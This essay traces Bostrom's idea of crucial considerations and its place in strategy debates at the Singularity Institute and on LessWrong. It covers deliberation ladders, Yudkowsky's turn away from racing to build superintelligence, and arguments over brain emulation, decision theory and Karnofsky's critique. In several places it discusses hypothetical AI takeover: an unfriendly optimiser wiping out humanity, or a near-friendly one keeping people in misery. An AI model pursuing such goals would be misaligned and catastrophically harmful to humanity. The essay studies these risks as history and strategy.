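# Crucial considerations in rationalist AI safety strategy: how an Oxford idea shaped thinking at the Singularity Institute and on LessWrong

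## What a crucial consideration is

A crucial consideration is an idea, argument or fact that, once a person takes it into account, overturns a conclusion about how to direct their efforts. The term comes from Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher who directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford University. The concept matters most to people who want to influence the far future, where mistakes are hard to notice. The Singularity Institute, an American nonprofit, and the members of the web forum LessWrong faced this problem when they began to worry about advanced artificial intelligence, because they wanted to help but could not be sure that their actions would. In their strategy writing, they concluded from this uncertainty that people should study the large strategic questions first and be slow to act while they don't know whether an action would help or harm.

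Bostrom (2014) used a hiker to explain the idea in *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy*, a talk at an Oxford conference on effective altruism (the movement that looks for the ways of doing the most good). The hiker is crossing a forest with a map, a compass and a heavy load of water. He is working out how much water he can pour away to walk faster without running out before he arrives. Then he looks more closely at the compass and finds that the magnet has come loose, so the needle could be pointing anywhere.

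His calculations about the water were correct, but they are no longer useful because he made them assuming he was walking the right way. He has learned only that he doesn't know which way is right. A crucial consideration can leave a person in that state as easily as it can point them in the opposite direction.

### The wording of 2007 and of 2014

According to *Crucial consideration*, a wiki entry on the EA Forum, the effective altruists' discussion site, Bostrom introduced the concept in a chapter for a 2007 book on nanotechnology. The chapter, *Technological revolutions* (Bostrom, 2007), is about how to judge a new technology ethically at its very beginning, when nobody can predict its long-term effects and it may go on to reshape culture and perhaps human nature. Towards the end, Bostrom raised the possibility that people have ignored some crucial consideration. If they thought of it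 and gave it due weight, it would convince them that their guiding beliefs and their struggles so far had been "orthogonal or worse" to the direction they would then think right. That is, their efforts would have brought them no closer to the goal or moved them further from it.

A year earlier, Bostrom had made a milder version of the point without using the term. In *Nanoethics and Technological Revolutions* (2006), he recalled that Gutenberg's press first mass-produced Bibles and helped to fuel the Renaissance and the scientific revolution, and that a few centuries later an improved version mass-produced *Mein Kampf*. He thought that studying such cases might make people humbler about anyone's ability to have a predictable positive influence on a technology. The 2007 chapter went beyond this general caution about foresight by suggesting that one missing argument could condemn a whole programme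 of work.

The 2014 talk gives a broad and a narrow definition of a crucial consideration. Broadly, it is a consideration that reveals the need for "a major change of direction or priority" rather than a minor course correction. The narrow definition, which Bostrom's slides for *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy* set out separately, is a consideration that "radically changes the expected value of pursuing some high-level subgoal". Expected value is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. A high-level subgoal is a large aim that someone pursues for the sake of a final one. For example, a person might want faster economic growth because they think it will make the long-run future better.

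The narrow definition holds the final standard fixed. Bostrom offered it for utilitarians, who judge actions by the total wellbeing that results, and he advised going back to the broad wording when utilitarianism itself is in doubt. A discovery can also meet the narrow definition without changing anyone's plans. For example, someone who learns that their best option is a thousand times better than they thought may carry on as before. The broad wording is closer to what matters in practice, which is whether the plan changes.

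### Size, rank and sign

An example with invented numbers illustrates the difference between an ordinary consideration and a crucial one. A charity can spend its budget on project A or project B. Project B reliably does 6 units of good. Project A does 20 units of good if it goes well and 80 units of harm if it goes badly. If *p* is the probability that it goes badly, the expected value of A is 20(1 − *p*) − 80*p*, or 20 − 100*p*. Before learning anything new, the charity believes that *p* is 10 percent, so it prefers A, with an expected value of 10 units, to B.

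| Revised chance that A goes badly | Expected value of A | Expected value of B | What has changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 8 | 6 | Size: A is worth less and is still the best choice |
| 15% | 5 | 6 | Rank: A still does good, but B does more |
| 30% | −10 | 6 | Sign: A does harm |

The first row is an ordinary adjustment, like the hiker's sums about water. The other two overturn the charity's conclusion. Once *p* passes 14 percent, the projects change rank. The loss from missing this can be modest. In the second row, a charity that continues with A gives up one unit but still makes the world better. Once *p* passes 20 percent, A changes sign, meaning that its overall expected effect goes from good to bad. Missing this is far more serious, because giving A more money or running it more efficiently now does more harm. Even without a project B, the charity would have no reason to continue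 with A, since doing nothing is better than doing harm.

Because the possible harm is several times larger than the possible benefit, a moderate revision of a single probability is enough to change the conclusion. Work on existential risks, meaning risks of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's potential, involves many bets like this.

### Components and ladders

Bostrom added two related terms. One is a crucial consideration component, which is an argument, idea or piece of data that does not overturn anything on its own but has a substantial chance of playing a central part in something that would. His remarks about insects can illustrate this. The huge number of insects changes few people's plans. But if insects also turned out to be sentient, a policy's effect on them might outweigh its effect on people, for someone who counts all suffering equally. So a researcher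 has some reason to keep track of an odd fact before knowing how to use it.

A deliberation ladder is a sequence of crucial considerations about one goal that point in opposite directions. Bostrom's warm-up example was whether to vote. A citizen should vote, to put the better candidate in office. But a single vote almost never decides an election, so the time is better spent elsewhere. Yet an election affects millions of lives, so even a one-in-several-million chance of deciding it is worth a walk to the polling station. His slides continue this way for ten steps, and he told the audience that he stopped there only because he had run out of steam.

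His second ladder is about whether to favour more funding for nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of molecules. The reasoning first came up in this case, and parts of it go back to the engineer Eric Drexler's book *Engines of Creation*. The slides replace "nanotechnology" with "X-Tech" because the same template could fit other technologies with large benefits and large dangers. The steps are as follows.

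1. Nanotechnology could bring great benefits in medicine, manufacturing and clean energy. Fund it.
2. It could also yield new weapons of mass destruction, which would pose an existential risk. Do not fund it.
3. If the technology is possible, somebody will almost certainly develop it sooner or later. If responsible people hold back, irresponsible people will get there instead. Fund it.
4. The responsible people are already ahead. Extra money would only bring the technology sooner and leave less time to prepare for the dangers. Do not add funding.
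5. Hardly anyone is preparing, and nobody will begin in earnest until a massive project is under way. A project that starts early starts from a lower level of technology and takes longer, which leaves more time for preparation. Push as hard as possible.
6. Other technologies affect the danger too. Superintelligence, a machine intellect far beyond the best human minds, could remove the risks of nanotechnology, whereas nanotechnology would not remove the risks of superintelligence. It is better for superintelligence to come first. Oppose extra funding.
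7. Opposition would make enemies of the nanotechnologists, and other scientists might take the opponents to be against science. A small group would lose influence over safeguards, where it might achieve something, for the sake of national budgets, where it can achieve very little. Do not oppose the funding.

Steps 4 and 5 both aim for more time to prepare, but they lead to opposite conclusions because they rest on different assumptions about when preparation starts. Suppose a project launched today would take twenty years, and one launched in fifteen years would take eight, thanks to better general technology. The early project would finish in year 20 and the late one in year 23. If people prepare all along, the late project gives them three more years. If they prepare only while a project is running, the early project gives them twenty years and the late one only eight. A large policy question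 therefore depends on a fairly ordinary fact about how institutions behave, and neither step includes any evidence about it.

The last step differs a little from the others. It keeps the conclusion that extra funding would be bad, but adds the conclusion that fighting the funding would be bad too. Bostrom suggested befriending the scientists at that point and trying to influence their work at the margin. A group can be right that an outcome is bad and still do harm by campaigning against it.

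Bostrom saw no clear reason to think that the deliberation had reached its limit at the seventh step. Every earlier step looked convincing until the next one was considered, so anyone who stops at a given step has to ask how far to trust it.

### Why ordinary life has fewer reversals

Few people face such reversals when trying to have a healthy family and a decent career. Bostrom offered four possible reasons why reversals would be common for a thoroughgoing utilitarian, who cares about the whole long-run future, and rare for everyone else.

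First, billions of people have tried to live good lives by ordinary standards, and they have had plenty of feedback. Evolution may also have fitted human preferences to the opportunities people can exploit. But a utilitarian's concerns extend over billions of years and include civilisations nobody has seen, so most of what counts lies outside anyone's experience.

The goal itself is also hard to understand. If the universe is infinite, it may already contain infinite amounts of happiness and misery. Adding a finite amount to an infinite total leaves the total unchanged, so the goal of increasing the total would give no guidance.

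Bostrom's third suggestion was that humanity may be fairly close to a pivot point in history, perhaps the arrival of superintelligence. People would then be near enough to see some of what will shape the future, but still too far away for the best course to be obvious. Someone with ordinary preferences has less at stake, since hardly anyone values raising a thousand children a thousand times as much as raising one.

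The fourth is that thinkers have only recently found some of the key concepts for exploring these questions and have not yet exhausted them, which would explain why the discoveries have come close together.

These are conjectures. Bostrom did not count reversals in different fields or test one explanation against another, and the four have different implications. If new tools are the main cause, reversals should become rarer as people finish applying them. Reversals may go on indefinitely if the main cause is lack of feedback, because nobody will be able to wait and check a claim about the distant future. The experience argument seems the strongest of the four, but it also raises a worry. Where evidence is thin, a clever new argument can change people's conclusions without being correct, so a long ladder may partly reflect how little anyone knows.

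### The order of technologies

Step 6 of the ladder applies Bostrom's more general principle of differential technological development, which is to slow down technologies that raise existential risk and speed up those that lower it. The principle does not require stopping any technology permanently. Bostrom paired it with his technological completion conjecture, which holds that all the important basic capabilities technology could provide will eventually be developed unless scientific and technological effort effectively ceases. If that is right, people have little influence over which dangerous technologies humanity will face, but more over the order in which they arrive.

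Applying the principle requires knowing whether faster progress in each field would be good or bad, which can be hard. One contested case is whole brain emulation, a detailed computer simulation of a particular human brain. In 2014, after what he described as a long analysis, Bostrom's tentative guess was against more funding for it, and he added that his research group held many different views.

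### The three groups

That group was the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which Bostrom founded at Oxford in 2005 with three researchers. It grew to a peak of about fifty and closed in 2024. Its central subject was macrostrategy, the study of how present actions affect humanity's long-run prospects. On his website, Bostrom compares people to ants carrying needles with little idea why they do it or whether it is good.

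Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on artificial intelligence, co-founded the Singularity Institute in 2000. It was renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. Its main concern was Friendly AI, its term for a self-improving AI whose goals stay beneficial, as opposed to unfriendly AI. Its staff and supporters had to decide how to divide their effort between designing or building a Friendly AI and strategy research, the study of which goals and interventions are worth pursuing.

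LessWrong is a forum on rationality and AI risk. It grew in 2009 out of Overcoming Bias, a blog Yudkowsky had written for. Many people who argued about AI strategy on LessWrong also followed or supported the institute's work.

The three groups knew one another. Bostrom greeted "friends" from MIRI in the audience of his 2014 talk, and he credits FHI with helping to incubate both AI safety research and the rationalist community around LessWrong. But Bostrom founded FHI, so this is his account of his own institute. The fact that the groups knew one another also doesn't show who took which idea from whom. The dates are another reason for caution, because the Singularity Institute reversed its founding aim within its first few years, before Bostrom published his 2007 chapter.

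## The Singularity Institute's first reversal and its contact with Oxford, 2000 to 2010

Yudkowsky and his co-founders, Brian and Sabine Atkins, set up the Singularity Institute to build smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible. They assumed that a mind more intelligent than any human would also have better morals. Around 2003 the institute turned to what researchers now call alignment, the problem of making sure an AI pursues good goals. By then Yudkowsky believed that the design he had once hoped to build would have wiped out humanity.

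Most of the detail comes from a series of blog posts Yudkowsky wrote in 2008. He wrote from memory, partly to teach lessons about reasoning, and could hardly bear to reread his old work. In *My Naturalistic Awakening*, Yudkowsky (2008) admitted that he was unsure of the order of events, let alone the years, and that people who had been there had already corrected him once. The posts are good evidence of how he later understood the change, but weaker evidence of what he thought at each point.

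### Why any superintelligence would do

As a teenager in 1996, Yudkowsky came across the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which self-improving machines soon far surpass human intelligence. He decided at once to spend his life creating one. In *My Childhood Death Spiral*, Yudkowsky (2008) traced his optimism to his experience of his own mind. He had worked out his code of ethics by thinking hard, so intelligence and goodness seemed to him to go together. When somebody asked how he knew that a superintelligence would be moral, he took the question as another attempt to downplay the value of intelligence.

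In 1997 Yudkowsky went further and tried to prove that building a superintelligence was the right thing to do. He reconstructed the argument in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* (2008). He argued that if life has no meaning, every outcome is worth zero, so people can ignore that possibility and plan as if life does have a meaning. Humans have argued for centuries about what the meaning is, which suggests that the problem is too hard for them, but a superintelligence could solve it. If the superintelligence killed everyone, he reasoned, then either that was the right thing to do, or nothing is right or wrong and the objection has no force.

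Yudkowsky later said that he couldn't even count the flaws in his 1997 argument. One is that the cancelling trick works equally well if every outcome is worth 100, because only differences between outcomes affect a choice. A more damaging flaw is that he had assumed, without noticing, that a logic able to compel any possible mind to act must be the same thing as what humans mean by "right". The argument therefore left out the possibility that some outcomes really matter but the machine has no tendency to pursue them.

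Some simple algebra, which is not Yudkowsky's, shows how much depended on this. Let *m* be the probability that anything matters, *G* the gain if a superintelligence finds out what matters and pursues it, and *L* the loss if it pursues something else. Let *r* be the probability that it pursues something else, given that something matters. The young Yudkowsky in effect took *r* to be zero, so the expected value of building was *mG*, which is positive however small *m* is. Once the possibility of loss is included, the expected value is *m*[(1 − *r*)*G* − *rL*]. If *L* equals *G*, building does harm in expectation once *r* exceeds 50 percent. Yudkowsky had considered *m* carefully but ignored *r*, although only *r* can change the sign of the expected value.

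Yudkowsky's strategy also depended on the premise that any superintelligence would be good, which meant it hardly mattered who built it or how. In *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth* (2008), he recalled that he had wanted people to try everything that looked as if it might work, preferably all at once and on the scale of the Manhattan Project. On that premise, adding another approach couldn't hurt. Without it, each extra approach adds another chance of disaster, and donations that speed up the work bring the disaster closer.

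### A doubt that did not change the plan

The consideration that would overturn the institute's founding aim appeared in its own publications before 2003. Yudkowsky had begun to study how to give an AI a morality in 2000. A year later, in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, he asked whether creating such a mind would benefit the world and set out design features meant to make it benevolent.

But the plan hardly changed. Yudkowsky added Friendly AI as a contingency, in case life turned out to be meaningless and there was no universal morality for the machine to discover. He gave up his 1999 idea for an open-source project with self-modifying programs, but he still wanted to start coding as soon as the institute had enough money and still thought researchers should share everything they learned. He also revisited his old arguments that governments would do a bad job of controlling new technology, and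 he still accepted most of them in 2008.

He later concluded that he had changed his mind too gradually. He could admit a 10 percent chance that he had been wrong, then 20 percent, and after each small shock he found new reasons for the same plan. He thought he should have declared what he called a "Halt, Melt, and Catch Fire" event, which meant stopping completely, no longer trusting any belief that rested on the failed assumption, and thinking the whole thing through again.

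It seems a little unfair to fault gradual changes of mind, since moving from 10 to 20 percent is fine if the evidence supports it. But the best plan can change abruptly, and early, while the belief behind it changes smoothly. Even at 10 percent, rushing ahead was a poor choice if a few years of study could have made the design safer. Yudkowsky partly saw this in 2001, when he argued that a builder should prefer a design known to be friendly over one that might or might not be. However, he treated this as a reason to add a precaution and did not ask whether anyone should be starting to build.

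### The optimisation process

A more general idea of what intelligence is finally broke Yudkowsky's confidence. In 2002 he was writing about how natural selection had produced the human mind when a reader, Emil Gilliam, asked whether his plans for AI stayed too close to the human pattern. Yudkowsky replied that a completely alien mind would probably be too difficult for engineers to build, since they wouldn't understand it while building it.

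Then he tried to write a science fiction story about an imaginary physical effect that forces a certain outcome by fixing the events that lead to it. The effect doesn't think and it hasn't evolved. He compared it with human intelligence and natural selection, and noticed that all three restrict the future to a small part of what is possible. He called anything that does this an optimisation process.

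Yudkowsky now pictured an AI as a model that links actions to outcomes, a ranking of those outcomes, and a machine that steers towards the highest-ranked one. This removed the temptation, common when people talk about an AI's "goals", to imagine somebody who wants things and might stop to ask whether those wants are wise. More intelligence makes the steering more powerful but does not improve the ranking. He thought that his 1997 design, to the extent that it was coherent at all, would have turned everything within its reach into generic tools, such as computers with no programs to run and stores of energy with no use.

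This removes the guarantee on which the institute had been founded and makes the designers responsible for getting the ranking right, though it does not prove that every advanced AI would be dangerous.

### Deciding not to build

Yudkowsky dated the realisation to late 2002 in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), while the LessWrong Wiki's *Yudkowsky's Coming of Age* puts the final break in 2003. He concluded that he had to stop and admit he wasn't ready. He found this hard because researchers who hoped to build a general AI, one able to do the full range of intellectual work, respected people who were writing code or ready to start once they had funding. They had no recognised place for somebody who intended to build such a machine but was still trying to work out how.

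He also rejected the standard argument for hurrying, which he had once made himself, that a careful project would lose to careless ones. He now suspected that researchers could easily imagine a rival finishing first but could not really imagine killing everyone by their own mistake. Even the best of the available projects could fail. He decided that the only rule that would have saved him in his earlier ignorance was to refuse to go forward until he knew it was safe.

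This has an obvious weakness as a general rule, because standing still is only safe if everyone else does too. Shane Legg, an AI researcher who later co-founded DeepMind, told Yudkowsky in the comments that solving friendliness would probably take longer than building the first powerful AI, so anyone who insisted on solving it first was unlikely to win. Legg also doubted that people could solve it without a concrete design to work on. Another commenter answered that getting there sooner is pointless unless the plan leads to a good outcome. That seems right, but it leaves open what a careful group should do about others who don't wait.

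A commenter called Dynamically Linked asked whether Yudkowsky had reconsidered if AI was the right route at all, or only how to build it. The commenter quoted a message of 9 December 2002 in which Yudkowsky said that he would like to see organisations work on enhancing human intelligence, and offered his ideas to anyone with at least a hundred million dollars a year. He had considered such strategies before he specialised in AI, but he thought that people weren't paying enough attention to support them and that computers were getting faster all the time. He had therefore compared the routes at some point, but the message does not show whether he did so again after the premise failed.

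The reversal did change what the institute was willing to publish. From 2005 to 2007 Yudkowsky and a few colleagues worked on the mathematics they thought a Friendly AI would need but published almost none of it, partly because they didn't want to speed up general AI without matching progress on safety. From about 2006 the institute put most of its effort into building communities around existential risk and better reasoning. In 2000 the institute had aimed to bring about an intelligence explosion, but *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a later paper by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, gave the institute's aim as reducing the risk that such an explosion would cause a catastrophe.

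### Astronomical waste

Around the time Yudkowsky stopped prioritising speed, *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) argued that safety matters far more than speed. The paper began with the huge number of happy people whom very advanced technology could sustain across the reachable universe. Each year of delay means that some of those lives never happen, so the loss from delay is extremely large. Bostrom concluded that utilitarians should maximise the probability that humanity eventually reaches that future, rather than advance technology as fast as possible, as the size of the loss might suggest.

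The reason is that a delay costs only the years it takes up, whereas extinction costs all of them. Some round numbers, chosen for illustration, make the comparison easier. Suppose that a civilisation could flourish for a billion years and has a 50 percent chance of getting started. Waiting *d* years raises that chance by an amount *s*. If every year is worth the same, waiting is worthwhile as long as

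(0.5 + *s*) × (1,000,000,000 − *d*) > 0.5 × 1,000,000,000.

One percentage point of extra safety (*s* = 0.01) is worth a delay of up to about 19.6 million years. A ten-year delay is worthwhile if it raises the chance of success by about five in a billion.

The calculation counts possible future people equally with people alive now. Someone who cares only about the present generation has much more reason to hurry, because a delay of a few decades could make most of that generation miss any benefits from the technology.

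Bostrom's argument also assumes that no other catastrophe happens during the delay. If there is a 0.1 percent chance of one each year, a ten-year delay has to raise the chance of success by about half a percentage point to be worth it, a million times more than if there were no such risk. The young Yudkowsky feared such a catastrophe, from nanotechnology weapons that would arrive before superintelligence, and thought this was a reason to hurry. Bostrom's argument doesn't refute that reason, which is about safety, but it does refute the case for hurrying to get the benefits sooner, at least for a utilitarian.

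*Astronomical Waste* could not have reversed the institute's founding aim unless the institute had already rejected the premise that every superintelligence was sure to be moral. If that premise were true, hurrying would add no risk from the AI, and even a small gain from speed would be worth having.

In *Ethical issues in advanced artificial intelligence*, which dates from 2003, Bostrom (2006) accepted that a superintelligence could easily surpass humans in moral thinking, to the extent that ethics is a matter of thinking. But its designers would have to specify its original motivations, and he thought it crucial that they make these friendly to humans. By 2003, Bostrom and Yudkowsky therefore agreed that a machine's intelligence did not determine its goals. Bostrom also discussed whether people should speed up or slow down the arrival of superintelligence.

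### How the two groups knew each other

The two men knew each other before either organisation existed. In the mid-1990s both took part in the extropians mailing list, where people interested in radical future technology discussed AI, nanotechnology and copying minds into computers. Bostrom joined in 1995. Other members included the economist Robin Hanson and Anders Sandberg, who later worked at FHI.

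The Singularity Institute hired Tyler Emerson as its executive director in 2004, and he established a formal link with Bostrom by bringing him in as an adviser. Bostrom was then a postdoctoral fellow at Yale and had not yet founded FHI.

In 2006 Yudkowsky wrote two chapters for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which Bostrom edited with Milan Ćirković and Oxford University Press published in 2008. One chapter argued for Friendly AI. The other, *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks* (Yudkowsky, 2006), opened with the observation that hardly anyone would prefer to destroy the world, and that people who did destroy it would be surprised to find out. This is close to Yudkowsky's own story, although the opening does not mention it. It also fits what Bostrom wrote about the printing press in the same year.

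Hanson and Yudkowsky were prominent writers on the blog Overcoming Bias, which began in November 2006. Hanson was also a research associate of FHI, which connected the blog to Oxford. In 2008 the two debated there whether a small project could improve its own tools fast enough to overtake the rest of the economy. Yudkowsky also wrote about his reversal on the blog, and Stuart Armstrong, who later joined FHI, was among the commenters on those posts.

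### One origin or two

Through these contacts, an idea from Oxford could easily have reached the institute by 2010. But they can't explain the reversal, which happened at least three years before Bostrom published his 2007 chapter. When Yudkowsky explained the reversal, he credited his work on natural selection and the unfinished story, and did not mention Bostrom.

The two men may not have arrived at the habit of looking for reversals independently. They had been reading the same mailing list for years, and either could have influenced the other. *Creating Friendly AI*, for instance, discussed selective support for some technologies over others in 2001, and Bostrom introduced the term "differential technological development" in 2002. Bostrom may have learned something from the institute about this idea, or both may have been drawing on older discussions. Eric Drexler, whose work informed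 part of Bostrom's nanotechnology ladder, had also read *Creating Friendly AI* and praised it.

Yudkowsky and Bostrom drew different enough lessons that their ideas plausibly had separate origins. Yudkowsky had found an error in a particular design, and he concluded that nobody should build a superintelligence without understanding it. In principle, a builder could meet that requirement by learning enough, and then go ahead. Bostrom was concerned with arguments nobody had thought of yet, and no amount of care over one design could show that they had all been found.

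The vocabulary is weak evidence for the same conclusion. In the five posts discussed here, Yudkowsky never used the phrase "crucial consideration", even though Bostrom's chapter had come out the year before. He did write that he had formed his early strategies in the total absence of Friendly AI "as a consideration", which is very close to Bostrom's idea.

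## Strategy questions reach LessWrong, 2011 and 2012

In 2008 a commenter asked Yudkowsky whether AI was the right route at all. Wei Dai, a LessWrong member with a background in mathematics and computing, took up that question in a 2011 post. The institute no longer wanted to rush towards superintelligence, but Yudkowsky still thought people should try to build a Friendly AI before anyone built an unfriendly one. Dai asked how people who shared his concern should nudge the future to give the best chance of a "positive Singularity", in which superintelligence arrives and things go well.

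Dai chose the word "nudge" deliberately. It seemed to him that Yudkowsky thought in terms of a quest to save the world, and he worried that this framing appeals to the part of the mind that wants to impress people rather than the part that plans.

### Smarter people first

Dai assumed that humanity would sooner or later want at least one Friendly superintelligence, since otherwise an unfriendly one would eventually appear or civilisation would collapse. People could build it from scratch, or they could improve human minds first and leave the job to the improved minds. Cloning or embryo selection could produce many more people as able as the mathematician John von Neumann. Drugs or surgery might help people already alive, and whole brain emulation would let people enhance human minds in software. Meanwhile, supporters of improving minds first could try to delay all significant AI projects.

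Dai's case rested on a guess that Friendly AI takes more intelligence to build than unfriendly AI. He thought humans were at best barely capable of building an unfriendly superintelligence, and that it would be a surprising coincidence if a Friendly one required no more ability. He also guessed that the risk of building an unfriendly AI by accident first rises and then falls as the builders get smarter. People of limited ability can't build anything dangerous. Somewhat smarter people can build a powerful machine but can't control it, and the smartest either solve the problem or see that they shouldn't try. It seems to follow that a small improvement in human intelligence could increase the risk.

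Yudkowsky had argued for working on AI first in his 2006 chapter on Friendly AI. If AI is much harder than enhancing people, he wrote, the enhanced people will arrive first and the work on Friendly AI will have done no harm. If AI is easier, just as building a 747 is easier than inflating a bird to the same size, waiting could be fatal. He therefore saw only a small range of cases in which deliberately not working on Friendly AI could help. He wasn't strongly confident of this, and said he might switch jobs if a safer and easier route turned up.

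Dai thought the "no harm done" step was wrong because it treated the difficulty of AI as a single quantity. Suppose that unfriendly AI is about as hard as enhancing people, while Friendly AI is much harder. An attempt at Friendly AI will then probably fail, and it will take money and talent away from enhancement. It may also speed up unfriendly AI, because ideas leak, competitors feel challenged, and the builders may make a mistake. On those assumptions, the institute's central project does more harm than good, even if everyone working on it is careful and well-meaning.

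The main objection in the comments was that enhancement would be too slow. If people are already clever enough to build an unfriendly AI, economic and political pressure might lead them to do so within a few decades, and a cloned genius would need about twenty years to grow up. Dai replied that Friendly AI would probably be too slow as well, because it must be at least as hard to build as unfriendly AI. The difficulty of enhancing people isn't tied to that of unfriendly AI in this way, and could turn out to be low. This is a good reason to think that enhancement has some chance of arriving before unfriendly AI, but it doesn't show that the chance is large.

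Another commenter asked why much smarter people would reduce the risk, when they might choose to speed up AI instead. Dai expected them to see the danger more clearly and to be less tempted to save effort on safety. That may be true, but their motives are hard to predict because no such people exist yet.

### Questions about sign

Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director, took Dai's question as the starting point for a series of LessWrong posts in 2012. He wanted to draw on a wider range of expertise than the institute had. He also thought people would have to predict how the future would develop and what they could do about it, because nobody can try several intelligence explosions and see which works best.

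The same fact is a reason to distrust the reasoning. Where people can run trials, a failed trial usually exposes a bad argument. Here, a wrong argument could persuade everyone and go untested until it was too late.

*AI Risk & Opportunity* began with an introduction, a history of earlier efforts and a timeline of ideas. The fourth instalment (Muehlhauser, 2012) listed 25 questions that Muehlhauser wanted answered. Some had already appeared in *So You Want to Save the World* (Muehlhauser, 2011), where he wondered whether the few capable researchers should work on the theory of controlling an AI or on strategic considerations. He returned to this in question 21 of the later list, on the value of strategy compared with direct progress.

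Many of the 25 questions are about how to do more of something Muehlhauser considered good, such as attracting money and talent. Others are about whether an activity helps or harms. In question 2 he asked whether to "push" on whole brain emulation, and whether some kinds of AI research reduce risk while others increase it. In question 3 he asked which open problems are safe to discuss. Work on AI risk can itself create risk through what Bostrom called information hazards, true information that does harm when it spreads. Muehlhauser wasn't sure whether this applied to decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose.

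Dai had acted on that doubt and mostly stopped working on decision theory because, he said, it seemed to help unfriendly AI as much as Friendly AI. Whatever its goals, a machine needs a sound way of making decisions, and Dai thought some designs might fail without one. A few people on LessWrong made up a large share of those working on decision theory for AI, so whether they continued might make a difference. The only safe topics he could see within Friendly AI were ethics and the philosophy of philosophy, and he didn't think more money would speed up either one much.

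Another member answered that decision theory can't be separated from the rest of the theory of Friendly AI, so if everyone stopped working on it, humanity would lose by default. He added that avoiding disaster until emulation arrives doesn't mean avoiding it afterwards, whereas a working Friendly AI would prevent disaster permanently.

To illustrate their disagreement with invented numbers, suppose humanity has a 30 percent chance of a good outcome once it reaches emulation or enhanced intelligence. If research on decision theory raises the chance of a disaster before that point by one percentage point, it lowers the chance of eventual success by 0.3 points. To be worthwhile, it has to raise the chance of solving Friendly AI early by at least that much. If the later chance of a good outcome is only 2 percent, the loss is 0.02 points and the research is much easier to justify. So whether to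 publish a piece of mathematics depended on how much better humanity's prospects would be decades later, and neither of them had much evidence about that.

A commenter called XiXiDu questioned whether Friendly AI research would do more good than harm. An unfriendly AI would kill everyone, he argued, but one that was almost friendly might keep people alive indefinitely in terrible conditions. Anyone who gives great weight to suffering might then prefer a machine that left the universe lifeless. Dai pointed out that such a machine could go wrong too, for instance if it could suffer or created other machines that could. He didn't reject the worry, but he thought it was too early to decide, and that the best response was an organisation that gathered information and stayed unattached to any one plan. Muehlhauser said that he personally wasn't committed to building a Friendly AI.

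### The emulation question

Whole brain emulation appealed to people who worried about alien machine minds, because a copy of a human brain would presumably start out with human motives. It could also run fast, so a team of emulated researchers might do thousands of years of thinking in a short time. Anna Salamon and Carl Shulman, then on the institute's staff, gave a talk in 2011 on emulation as a platform for creating safe general AI. MIRI (2014) later released the talk.

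The institute held a two-day workshop after its 2011 conference, the Singularity Summit, where participants considered whether people should speed up brain emulation. Their main worry was that the research could also help somebody build neuromorphic AI, which borrows the brain's methods without copying any particular person. To copy a brain, researchers need to understand neurons and the smaller systems they form, and they will probably be able to simulate some of those systems well before a whole brain. Somebody could then use that knowledge to build a machine that might be as powerful as an emulation without having human motives. Muehlhauser's list included two questions about this, on how strongly neuroscience contributes to AI rather than emulation and whether there is a safe way to copy people that doesn't lead to neuromorphic AI.

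One LessWrong reader doubted that neuromorphic AI would come first. He reasoned that engineers have had transistors for decades without being able to build a mind from them, and that artificial neurons might not help much more. Someone replied that neurons are already well suited to building intelligence and that the brain is a working example of how to connect them.

The workshop participants put the chance of a good outcome at roughly 14 percent if AI designed from scratch came first. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance is 30 percent if emulations come first and 5 percent if neuromorphic AI does. Extra funding for brain research will sometimes cause one of these two to arrive before AI designed from scratch. The funding raises the overall chance of a good outcome only if emulations come first in more than 36 percent of those cases.

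The funding's effect also depends on timing. If the funding moves ten percentage points of probability from AI designed from scratch to the two brain-based routes, split equally, the chance of a good outcome rises by about a third of a percentage point. But if it also brings superintelligence forward, and the lost preparation lowers that chance by more than a third of a point, the funding makes a good outcome less likely overall.

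The participants treated timing as the most important tiebreaker. They thought that work on emulation would, if anything, bring superintelligence sooner, and that this would be worse. Their best guess was therefore that humanity should not accelerate emulation, though the written report acknowledged many shortcomings in how the organisers had collected the estimates. Bostrom reached a similar tentative view in 2014.

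Dai noticed that the timing argument should count equally against speeding up AI designed from scratch. Muehlhauser agreed, and said the institute had already recommended against it. Neither conclusion ruled out picking particular topics within a field. Dai thought emulation might offer more topics than Friendly AI where research would give little help to rival designs.

Stuart Armstrong of FHI disagreed and recommended pushing for emulation, with scanning technology first and an emphasis on copying actual people. Putting scanning first makes sense as a response to leakage, since good scanners might let researchers copy a brain before they understood it well enough to imitate its design. Armstrong thought Friendly AI was unlikely to be ready in time and wanted somebody to explore the alternatives.

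Even if emulations came first, it wasn't clear how much that would help. The member who had defended decision theory pointed out that people trying to build a general AI could use emulated researchers too, and gain the same extra time. Dai thought the race would at least be fairer. As things stood, he argued, Friendly AI would need far more talent and money than its rivals because it was so much harder, but a group slightly ahead in emulation might gain control of the technology and then have no pressing reason to build an AI at all. The other member doubted that such a group would be wise enough to wait, and saw this as a reason to develop the theory beforehand, so that waiting would seem respectable.

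More than a decade later, according to Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023), researchers had never reached a consensus on whether the neuroscience behind emulation would boost general AI without helping safety. But many people had changed their views on how soon general AI would arrive, which led some of them to ask whether they could speed emulation up enough to matter. Foresight Institute's *2024 Foresight Neurotech, BCI and WBE for Safe AI Workshop* (2024) presented faster emulation as a possible way to change the order in which the technologies arrive.

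### Karnofsky's critique

People had repeatedly asked GiveWell, which evaluates charities for donors, to assess the institute. In May 2012 Holden Karnofsky, GiveWell's co-executive director, declined to recommend it in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. He thought the institute's work on Friendly AI would most likely have no effect on the risk of extinction, but would increase the risk if it had any.

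His first objection was that a supposedly Friendly AI would be extremely dangerous. He put the chance of disaster from switching one on at over 90 percent, even if the institute had a formal argument that its design was safe and a hundred of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked it. He quoted a comment by Dai, who had compared the problem with cryptography, where experts still find mistakes in security proofs, or in the definitions of security they use, after decades of work on the methods. Karnofsky's underlying worry was that complex plans usually fail without feedback along the way.

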